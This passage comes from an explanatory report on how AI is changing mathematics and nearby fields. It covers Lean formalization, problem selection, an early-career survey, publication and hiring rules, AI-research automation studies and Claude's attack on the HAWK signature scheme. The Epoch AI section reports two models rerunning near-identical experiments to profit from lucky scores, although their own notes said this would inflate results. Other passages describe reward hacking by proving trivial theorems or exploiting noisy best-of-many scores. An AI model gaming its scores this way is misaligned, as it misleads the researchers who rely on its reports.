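Gauss's sphere-packing code had similar problems. Hariharan and colleagues found proofs hundreds of lines long, which are hard to maintain, and separate proofs of trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. They noted that generating the proof had been easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. In April 2026 they were still cleaning it up. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that by October the team had decided the cleanup was more trouble than it was worth, thrown the code away and started writing a better version, still with plenty of help from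 AI.

AI can make code much shorter, as the 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof shows, but short code isn't necessarily general. People also have to review whatever goes into Mathlib. By mid-2026 it had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting, or over 90 for each of the 28 people who can accept them. Its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI system has written for them, so they can't submit millions of lines that nobody has read.

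### Formalizing everything quickly or building a library

Whether formalization is nearly solved depends on what it is for. Anthropic's researchers believe it is now possible to formalize large parts of mathematics, which would expose errors in the literature and reduce the work of refereeing. Yang-Hui He wants everything in Mathlib soon, because even the best journals have published incorrect papers. According to EPFL's *IC Colloquium*, the abstract of a talk by Poiroux, AI systems went in roughly a year from barely formalizing undergraduate-level statements to handling whole papers and textbooks.

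Avigad and colleagues would also like to see almost all of mathematics formalized, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem or Viazovska's result, so formalizing them is valuable only if mathematicians can use the code to generalize the theorems, connect them with other fields or improve the concepts. They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all," and they worry that a rushed effort would waste millions of dollars and discourage people from doing the job properly.

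Buzzard has said things that support both views. In September he told Anthropic that AI-made formalizations were "now robust enough to be built upon." Six weeks later, he and his coauthors wrote that the Fermat code probably had little ongoing value. The two remarks are compatible. Claude's agents could build thousands of theorems on one another's work, but that doesn't make the code useful to mathematicians.

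The optimists have the stronger case about new results. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean proof played a key role in establishing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, whose written proof was mostly incomprehensible. A formal proof can be ugly, repetitive and impossible to maintain if the only question is whether a new theorem is true. AI can increasingly determine whether a theorem is true with little human help when Mathlib already has the definitions needed to state it.

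For mathematics as a whole, the case for building a library is stronger, because sharing definitions leaves experts with fewer to check. If ten projects each state a theorem with their own definition of the same object, experts have to check ten definitions instead of the one in a shared library. Duplicated proofs are less of a problem, because a kernel can check them. If AI systems can rebuild any missing theory when they need it, duplicating the proofs wastes only computing time.

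AutoformBench's tasks are separate, so it does not test whether AI can build such a library. Arnal and colleagues suggest that the next step is to test whether agents can notice that several results need the same missing theory and build it once for all of them.

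## Choosing problems and understanding the results

Before anyone can prove a theorem, someone has to decide that it is worth stating, and afterwards other people have to work out what it is useful for. AI has greatly reduced the work of proving theorems, so choosing problems and understanding results now make up a larger share of the work that remains.

### What makes a question worth asking

A kernel can't be used to judge whether a question is worth asking, because that depends mostly on things outside the proof, such as what mathematicians already know and what they will later do with the answer. An AI system rewarded for every accepted theorem could keep earning rewards forever by proving 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and so on.

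Some of the facts that determine a problem's value don't exist yet when someone poses it. Fermat's Last Theorem only rules out solutions to certain equations, and few other results depend on it. The work that led to its proof was far more valuable, because it connected elliptic curves with modular forms, and number theorists have used that connection on many other problems. Fermat could not have predicted this in the 1630s, because modular forms were not yet known.

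Mathematicians call a question *fruitful* if work on it links two areas, produces a method that solves other problems, or leads to definitions that other people use. An idea can be fruitful before anyone can state it exactly. Burtsev and colleagues give the example of Richard Feynman's path integral, which describes a quantum system by combining all the ways something could happen. Mathematicians have never made it fully rigorous, so a proof checker could not have verified it, but it has given them new ways to tell knots apart and to count shapes in complicated spaces.

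Open problems also help people judge theories. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to OpenAI's October release, Henry Wilton describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries. They give a field long-term goals and a way to measure progress.

Solving a problem by unexpected means can remove a way to measure a theory's progress. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and William Gasarch, says that P versus NP is now the biggest open problem in mathematics because the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. In November Anthropic proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Researchers had developed geometric complexity theory with that result as an early goal. Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic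 geometry, and Fortnow could not say what this means for the programme. The theory may still be worth developing, but its supporters can no longer use this problem to test it.

### Programs that propose conjectures

Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, searched for relationships between numbers that describe networks of connected points. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between two points in a connected network, counted in links, is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. In a chain of four points, for example, the six pairs are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 links apart, an average of about 1.7, and the largest such set has two points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

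The Ramanujan Machine, described in *Nature* in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as e and π. It calculates candidates to many decimal places and keeps the ones that match. A formula of this kind for e is

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …))))

Stopping at the 7 gives 2.71833, while e is 2.71828. More terms give a closer match, but no number of matching digits is a proof.

Both programs could automatically test whether a conjecture looked true, but not whether it mattered. It took a person to notice later that some of Graffiti's patterns were useful in chemistry, where networks represent molecules.

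Burtsev and colleagues describe two later projects in which people directed the search and used machine learning to help. In 2021, researchers had a broad idea that the algebraic and geometric properties of knots were related, and AI helped them narrow it to one precise conjecture, which they then proved. In 2022, a group that included Yang-Hui He used AI to analyse large collections of elliptic curves and noticed that some of the curves' properties formed wave-like bands when plotted. They called these bands *murmurations*, after the flocking of starlings. In both projects, people chose the subject and the data, and decided which pattern to name or prove.

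Other researchers are trying to automate that judgment. A theory grows when someone defines new concepts from old ones, and most of the possible concepts are useless. For example, the whole numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes, and the numbers with exactly 17 divisors are the sixteenth powers of primes. The definitions are equally precise, but only the first has turned out to be important. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes EvoAbstract, which uses a language model to devise rules for scoring concepts as a theory develops. In elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields, its rules led to significantly better discoveries than rules people had written in advance. But mathematicians already know both areas very well, so this mostly tests whether a program can rediscover good ideas.

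*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that developers of agents that explore without a fixed goal often use a language model to judge what is interesting, but don't compare its judgments with what people select. The paper makes that comparison for theorems and finds that the model's judgments and measurable features of a theorem each capture part of what mathematicians choose, so combining them works better than using either alone. This is a sensible first test, but a system that matched past choices perfectly would also copy mathematicians' blind spots.

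Some of the other work it cites measures how interesting a theorem is by *compression*, roughly how much the theorem shortens everything else. A lemma that takes 50 lines to prove and saves 10 lines in each of 30 other proofs makes the library 250 lines shorter. An AI system could find those 30 proofs when someone adds the lemma, but it couldn't count the proofs that nobody has written yet, and those are what make a definition like that of a modular form valuable.

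Opinions about AI's originality have changed faster than the evidence about the questions it poses. In February Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the Fields medalist Martin Hairer, who had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. In October the mathematician Roman Sauer called two of OpenAI's solutions "deeply creative". They used a construction that Sauer had relied on in earlier papers and applied it to two very different problems. Carrying a method into a distant area is part of what makes mathematics fruitful, so this counts against Hairer's view. But people had posed both problems, and Jiang and colleagues still list generating conjectures and concepts among the main priorities for future work.

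### Where AI systems get their problems

So far, people have supplied almost all the questions. The blogger dsleo (2025) describes how the Erdős problems on Bloom's website became the next target after AI did well at the 2025 olympiad. The sequence conjectures came from an encyclopedia, and First Proof's questions came from mathematicians' unpublished work. Company staff also choose problems, as Alpöge did with the Riemann hypothesis.

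OpenAI evidently aimed at the problems that specialists cared about most. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory in that section of the October release. Wilton complained that OpenAI hadn't explained how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed. OpenAI didn't explain the selection in its announcement, but the second complaint is only partly fair because it did publish statistics on the number of attempts.

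Someone can also give a problem to an AI system before the researchers working on it publish it. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, quote a member of a research group that had decided to solve its problems with little AI. The group showed unfinished work to a visiting student, who gave one of the group's problems to an AI system anyway and privately sent the proof to the head of the group.

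Such experiences make people more secretive. One respondent now fears sharing work in progress, and another says that authors can no longer mention open problems or future directions in a paper. If many mathematicians behave this way, the published lists of open problems will shrink, because AI is solving the old problems while people hold back new ones. Companies could ask their models for more questions, but present evidence suggests these would be worse than the ones mathematicians pose.

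### Cheap attempts and scarce attention

Choosing problems well arguably matters less than it used to. A failed attempt uses only computing time, so a company can run its AI on thousands of problems and see which ones it solves, rather than selecting them carefully beforehand.

The opposing argument is that somebody has to read the results. In 2016, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved with Adam Yedidia that the standard axioms of set theory can't determine the 8,000th "busy beaver" number, which measures the longest that a program of a given size can run before it stops. By October 2026, a rapid series of AI-assisted improvements had reduced 8,000 to 230, and Aaronson (2026) had not kept track of them all. If someone who proved a theorem can't keep up with the improvements to it, other people will probably miss most of them.

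If one specialist needed two weeks to absorb each of OpenAI's 722 papers, reading them all would take nearly 28 years. Thousands of mathematicians could share the work, but only a handful may be qualified to read any particular paper, and they have other work to do.

Both arguments are partly right. When attempts take little effort, choosing which known problem to attack matters less, and choosing which solved ones to study matters more. The first argument also depends on already having a good list of problems. OpenAI could try thousands of questions and get important theorems because mathematicians had spent decades deciding which questions belonged on the list. A model that tried 4,000 random statements would have produced much less interesting papers.

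### A survey of early-career mathematicians

Graduate students and postdocs have most of their careers ahead of them, so their plans will affect who is available to understand AI's results. Brandenberger and colleagues, all at MIT, surveyed 268 of them between September 17 and October 8, 2026. About 85% were graduate students, and most worked in pure mathematics. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States.

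Of the 266 people who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, adds that more than three-quarters felt less motivated to do research, and that over half of those who used AI in their research didn't enjoy it. Still, of the 181 who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% used their own money.

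These percentages may not hold for young mathematicians in general. The survey spread through colleagues' email lists, word of mouth and conference chat groups, so nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. Those who were worried about AI had more reason to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues say that the survey isn't rigorous data collection and that their views may have affected the questions. Almost all the answers arrived before OpenAI's October release, which probably changed some minds.

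The main question also recorded only whether the probability had gone up or down, so someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. It didn't mention AI, although the rest of the survey did. Computational Complexity partly attributes the difficult academic job market in theoretical computer science to universities' finances and US visa policy. It is worrying that 70% of respondents report a fall in confidence, but a university can't tell from this how many of them will leave.

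Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of the free responses, chosen at random, from people who agreed to anonymous quotation. Several people describe the risk of spending months on a public conjecture that AI might settle in an afternoon, and one had already avoided at least two projects for this reason. Another finds it harder to justify small steps towards a theory once someone has solved its test problem by brute force.

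Others are more hopeful. One gets more done and has more time to choose and formulate problems, but expects AI to overtake people at that too within a year or so. Another is relieved that publishing new results may soon count for less, because that could end the pressure to publish constantly.

### Conferences and hiring committees

Theoretical computer scientists also prove theorems, and submissions to one of their leading conferences, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), have risen as proofs have become easier to write. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports about 800 submissions for each of the 2025 and 2026 conferences and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665. Submissions to two other theory conferences grew by 50% and 66% in a year.

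The organisers say that AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them. Their new rules, which they call experiments, try to limit the number of papers and to make authors show that they understand what they submit:

- Nobody can be an author of more than five submissions.
- All authors must be human, and reviewers see their names. STOC's *Call for Papers* makes them responsible for everything in the paper.
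- The papers are public, which also lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality.
- Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains it on screen. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.
- Authors and reviewers can both use AI, but must disclose it.

Some people who know their field very well are finishing more work, so the number of submissions doesn't show how many authors failed to understand their own papers. Reviewers have the same amount of work either way. If three people review each paper, 1,665 papers need about 5,000 reviews, or 50 for each of the 99 committee members unless outsiders help. The videos would take about 700 hours to watch. Reviewers don't have to watch them, so the videos' main effect may be to discourage people who couldn't make one.

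Another leading theory conference, FOCS, is considering changes. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask whether selecting the best papers should still be a priority, or whether spreading results and bringing people together matters more.

Universities face a similar difficulty when they hire. A group of theory faculty has proposed that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, along with any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by asking them to explain a proof at a blackboard. This would favor a candidate who spent a year on one good theorem over one who spent the year prompting an AI system for thirty theorems.

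According to Huiberts's *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, the British national research evaluation and the main German and Dutch funding agencies already look at only a few publications per person. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did.

A limit of three papers removes the reward for quantity, but candidates who can afford the best models may still have the three most impressive papers. One survey respondent fears a "class struggle" over access to the best models. The tests of understanding deal with unequal access better, because a candidate can't buy the ability to answer questions at a blackboard. Disclosure is a weaker safeguard. Fortnow expects people to word their statements about AI use carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees start to judge them.

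Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October to discuss the same problems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change what they reward as the relative value of different kinds of work changes. A committee that counted only new theorems, for example, would give little credit to someone who made an AI proof understandable. The report also calls for publications to make room for databases, interactive work and exposition.

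### Rules for releasing results

The flood of papers comes partly from AI companies. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, calls for action on AI in mathematics generally. The most detailed advice to companies comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

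AGMAI's nine members include Timothy Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and Hairer. According to AGMAI, OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that the members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say in public beyond ordinary confidentiality.

AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) came out on September 29, a week before OpenAI's October release, and OpenAI says it drew on the recommendations.

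| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while looking at alternatives |
| Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Didn't name the model, gave prompts and summaries for ten proofs, and estimated the average computing |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Released complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results |
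| Explain how it chose the problems and how many similar ones it failed to solve | Published the number of attempts |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, with independent non-profits deciding what to support | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI followed part of nearly every recommendation from AGMAI, which has no power to enforce them. But OpenAI rejected AGMAI's first request, that companies stop testing advanced problems on models outsiders can't use, saying it needs such tests to develop better tools.

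The recommendation about funding could matter most. AGMAI wants companies to pay for the work of understanding their results but not direct it. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, summarises how this could work, with independent non-profits running fellowships and conferences. If a company chose which of its theorems people studied, it would be selecting problems for mathematicians too, and it could favour theorems that advertised its products.

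### Whether a proof that nobody understands advances mathematics

People can use a theorem without knowing why it is true. Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, they no longer need to assume it in many other theorems, though nobody has read the whole proof. People can also learn from a result what to stop trying. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. An obvious method takes about n² steps, and many computer scientists believed that no method could do much better. A recent algorithm takes about n^1.9992. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, this saves only about 1% of the steps. The algorithm is useless in practice, but because of it, nobody needs to keep trying to prove that n² is the best possible.

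Fortnow goes further and asks why anyone should still read proofs. He argues that Lean has checked most of the new ones, that ChatGPT can adapt an old proof to a related theorem, and that you can plan new projects from a theorem's statement alone. Gasarch replies that people read proofs for enlightenment, as they read history.

Many mathematicians think the main point of mathematics is understanding. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, write that much of the value of mathematics lies in people's engagement with it, including understanding, explaining and thinking together. AGMAI takes a similar view, partly on grounds of responsibility. An author traditionally understands the paper and can answer questions about it, but someone who has only prompted a model may be unable to do either.

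There is also a practical objection. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues needed to understand an AI-generated paper to continue a project, but couldn't work out what its main theorem said. None of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly, and the project had stalled for several weeks. A kernel could confirm that the theorem is true, but that wouldn't help this person, who might have needed only a clear statement of it.

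A proof that nobody understands still advances mathematics, because people can build on the theorem. If AI systems can extend one another's proofs, new theorems will keep coming, but people who wanted to know why they are true will be left without an explanation. If people still have to choose the directions, the loss is greater, because choosing good problems depends on understanding the solutions to old ones. Alpöge knew where to steer Claude because somebody had explained Stepanov's proof well enough for others to see what it resembled. The next mathematician would find much less to recognise in a 17-million-line proof.

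### Explanations written by AI

AI could also help people understand the results. AGMAI notes that a language model can easily make a first draft much better, and asks companies to do this before they release anything. It accepts that current models may not match the exposition and attribution expected of mathematicians. Wilton found that the quality of OpenAI's papers varied wildly, and thought it would take months to check and digest those in a single area. OpenAI has promised better exposition.

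AI explanations seem most useful to someone with a specific question about an existing paper. One survey respondent now understands papers much faster because they usually don't have to wait for an advisor or another expert to answer. Another asks AI to go through arguments step by step and finds that each time they do this, the next paper is harder to work through alone. Neither account includes a measure of how much the respondent learned. Both could be true, since AI can help someone get through one paper while weakening their ability to read later ones.

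A third respondent compares an AI proof to a bridge between two mountains. Every plank is solid, but someone who has only walked across has never touched the valley walls and doesn't know why the bridge had to be there. Before AI, the respondent adds, you could usually ask someone who had made the climb.

For some AI results, an expert can still do part of that job. The Unique Games Conjecture is roughly that for certain puzzles, no fast algorithm can find even a decent approximate solution. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture, gave a talk on its proof in October 2026, the same month the proof appeared (Aaronson, 2026, *Podcast about the Topic*). Few AI-made theorems will have someone so well prepared to explain them, and training more such people takes years. One survey respondent got started by doing a tedious calculation for an older student's project. AI could now do that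 calculation, but the respondent thinks supervisors should keep giving such work to students because that is how they learn.

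## Mathematics compared with other research fields

Drug development has far more physical constraints than mathematics, because its trials last for years. Software and AI research are closer to mathematics because they also run on computers, and AI companies profit directly from speeding them up.

| Field | Time to test one idea | Automatic check | What AI has produced | What slows the field now |
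|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Seconds to a day, once a formal proof exists | Complete for proofs, none for the value of a question | Proofs of famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis | Missing definitions, choosing problems, understanding results |
| Software | Seconds to hours | Partial: tests cover only the cases someone thought of | Eight times as much new code per day at Anthropic | Deciding what to build, reviewing the code |
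| AI research | Hours to months of computing | Partial: benchmark scores, which vary by chance | Faster improvement of Anthropic's models | Chips, judging what an experiment means |
| Codebreaking | Hours, on a weakened version of the code | Nearly complete: a recovered key works or it doesn't | An attack that sank a proposed US standard | Replacing the codes already in use |
| Drug development | Years | None for the benefit to patients | A drug in its last stage of trials | The trials |

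### Software

Software development was probably the first field where AI changed daily work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, uses this measure to track the longest tasks that the best models can complete in half of their attempts. The length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours by May 2026.

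This ability didn't immediately make programmers faster. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) reported in February that when it later tried to repeat the measurement, 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the new estimate of AI's benefit was likely too low. Still, developers who won't do some tasks without AI, even for an experiment, have already changed how they work.

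Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. The condition is also demanding. For example, the original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 230 times as long as the compact version that replaced it five days later.

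Most software also lacks a checker like Lean's kernel. A program that sorts names can pass a hundred tests and still misplace a name with an accent if nobody tested that case. Programmers can use Lean to prove that a program does what it should, but someone has to state exactly what that is. A payroll system's full requirements are much longer than the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the people who order such a system often discover what they want only after using it.

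### METR's estimate for AI research

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that the models gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

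Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

The estimate of two is very rough. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Readers can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

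A lasting increase of even 40% would matter a great deal, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But people still direct the work. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In mathematics, by contrast, a single prompt to a single agent produced most of OpenAI's October results.

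### Two tests of complete research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do a whole AI research project by giving them the questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and a separate computing allowance for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

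They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. They started from hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

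When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats but kept the same approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Newer models might do better. But the faults were obvious, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

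Epoch AI set a narrower task, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that neither model had seen. In the published method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train AI models, and no internet access.

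GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous estimate, but it made training much slower. After Epoch AI corrected for the slowdown and excluded gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments and benefited from the luckiest results, although both had recorded in their notes that this would inflate their scores.

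Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on descriptions of the human method, but neither fully matched it. Fable 5.1 started to build the method but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. Getting an experiment to run is a different skill from working out why a method that should help doesn't, so their conclusion need not conflict with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that the engineering went well.

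### Why experiments are harder to automate than proofs

Repeated attempts help in mathematics because a proof assistant's kernel rejects failed proofs, but they can do harm when experiments are noisy. Suppose a new training method has no effect, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will score, on average, about 1.9 points above the true level. A system rewarded for its best score would learn to run useless methods many times. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the winning experiment from scratch, but that takes more computing.

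Computing is already a heavier burden here than in mathematics, where Lean can check most proofs within minutes. Epoch AI's 3,000 GPU-hours would take more than two weeks on a machine with eight GPUs. More machines help only when experiments can run in parallel, and a researcher who needs the result of one to plan the next has to wait.

Research goals in other fields are often vague too. A theorem has an exact statement, while a question about how to control a model's personas has no rule for deciding when it has been answered. Researchers usually rely on each other's opinions instead, which are far less consistent than a proof assistant's kernel. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

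AI reviewers might eventually fill part of this gap, since a reliable reviewer could supply the reward that open-ended research lacks. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers in the study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have judged them just as well.

Much of the work on a new model may consist of raising a known score, which agents do well, rather than answering open questions. That could explain how Anthropic's models can be improving twice as fast even though agents fail at whole projects. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work is of this kind. If the share is large, AI research could speed up a great deal before agents learn to judge research. Similarly, in mathematics, AI has advanced quickly at proofs while people still choose most of the problems.

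### A drug in Phase 3

On September 9, 2026, the first patient in a Phase 3 trial received rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs that Insilico Medicine found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before a company asks for approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, 2026). If things go well, the lead investigator expects approval in three to four years, in 2029 or 2030.

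Within twelve weeks of that first dose, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and settled the invariant subspace problem. Better models can't speed up the rentosertib trial in the same way, because the investigators have to observe patients' lungs. A model released next year might design a better drug, but that drug would need its own trials.

AI has still changed how biologists work. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, biologists now report using language models almost as much as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use language models widely for reading the literature, writing and coding. A field's daily work can therefore change a good deal without its main results arriving any sooner.

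### What forecasters expected

AI researchers did not expect AI to succeed early in mathematics. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 of them when AI would reach various milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2018). The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of folding laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022 and of matching the best students on the Putnam competition by about 2050, close to the date for writing a bestselling book. The date for proving theorems good enough for top journals was about a decade later than for the Putnam.

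AxiomProver, a formal prover from Axiom, solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, about 25 years earlier than forecast. Robots were forecast to match a shop assistant at folding laundry by 2022, but none could by then.

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with almost 3,000 researchers and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and thought it might download and fine-tune an open language model by itself as soon as 2028. They put solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, more than 20 years away, and expected a machine to install the wiring in a new house before then.

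The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were already fine-tuning open models in mid-2026, so that forecast was about two years too late. The forecast for a famous mathematical problem was about two decades too late. A likely reason is that forecasters ranked tasks by how hard people find them. Far fewer people can prove a major theorem than can wire a house, but only the proof can be checked exactly and with little effort.

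The forecasters were less wrong than these dates suggest, because the milestone for journal theorems required AI to routinely both choose and prove theorems without help. AI hasn't done that. A person chose the Riemann hypothesis and steered Claude towards the proof.

People inside AI companies have been surprised too. In May 2026 Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi he hoped that AI and mathematicians might jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030, but said the models could not yet write hundred-page proofs. Within about three months, Claude wrote a proof of more than a hundred pages.

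Forecasters correctly predicted which parts of AI research would be automated first, but underestimated how quickly it would happen. Owen (2024) interviewed researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found the same two years later. Before that experiment, however, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

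### HAWK

Cryptography is the clearest case of faster mathematics changing something outside mathematics. HAWK was a *digital signature scheme*, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and had entered it in a competition for future US standards. Its security depended on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, an attacker had to find a way to turn one description of a lattice into another of the same lattice.

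Anthropic announced on July 28 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Constantin's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

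The attack roughly halves a scheme's bits of security. A scheme with 128 bits should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, and one with 64 bits about 2⁶⁴. A million computers that each performed a billion steps per second would need about five hours for 2⁶⁴ steps, but about 10¹⁶ years for 2¹²⁸, which is far longer than the age of the universe.

Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* why doubling the size of HAWK's keys would not have saved it. Larger keys could restore the lost security, but they would have removed HAWK's whole appeal, which was that it was more efficient than the alternatives. Green also points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended well-known tools that any specialist could have tried, so scarce expert attention had protected HAWK more than the difficulty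 of the problem had.

The transfer was unusually fast for two reasons. The attack came as a program that could recover the key of a weakened version of HAWK within a few hours, so nobody had to take a long argument on trust. HAWK was also not yet in use, so its designers only had to make a decision.

In a second result from the same project, Claude sped up an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The full cipher scrambles data through more rounds, and no system in use was at risk.

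Replacing a code that people already use takes much longer than breaking one. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography used on the internet. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that the current US standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that Claude also found a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of those standards, but that the attack is far from practical.

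The US standards agency NIST is considering an earlier end date for older codes, and Google plans for its Chrome browser to stop trusting one common type of website certificate. CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026) cites former government experts who see these moves more as preparation for an uncertain future than as a response to any serious break. AI can find a weakness in days, but it can't make organisations such as banks and hospitals update their software and devices, which they must do before the new codes protect anyone.

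### Why most theorems don't shorten laboratory work

HAWK's security was a mathematical claim, so a mathematical result could disprove it directly. Very little laboratory work depends on a mathematical conjecture in this way.

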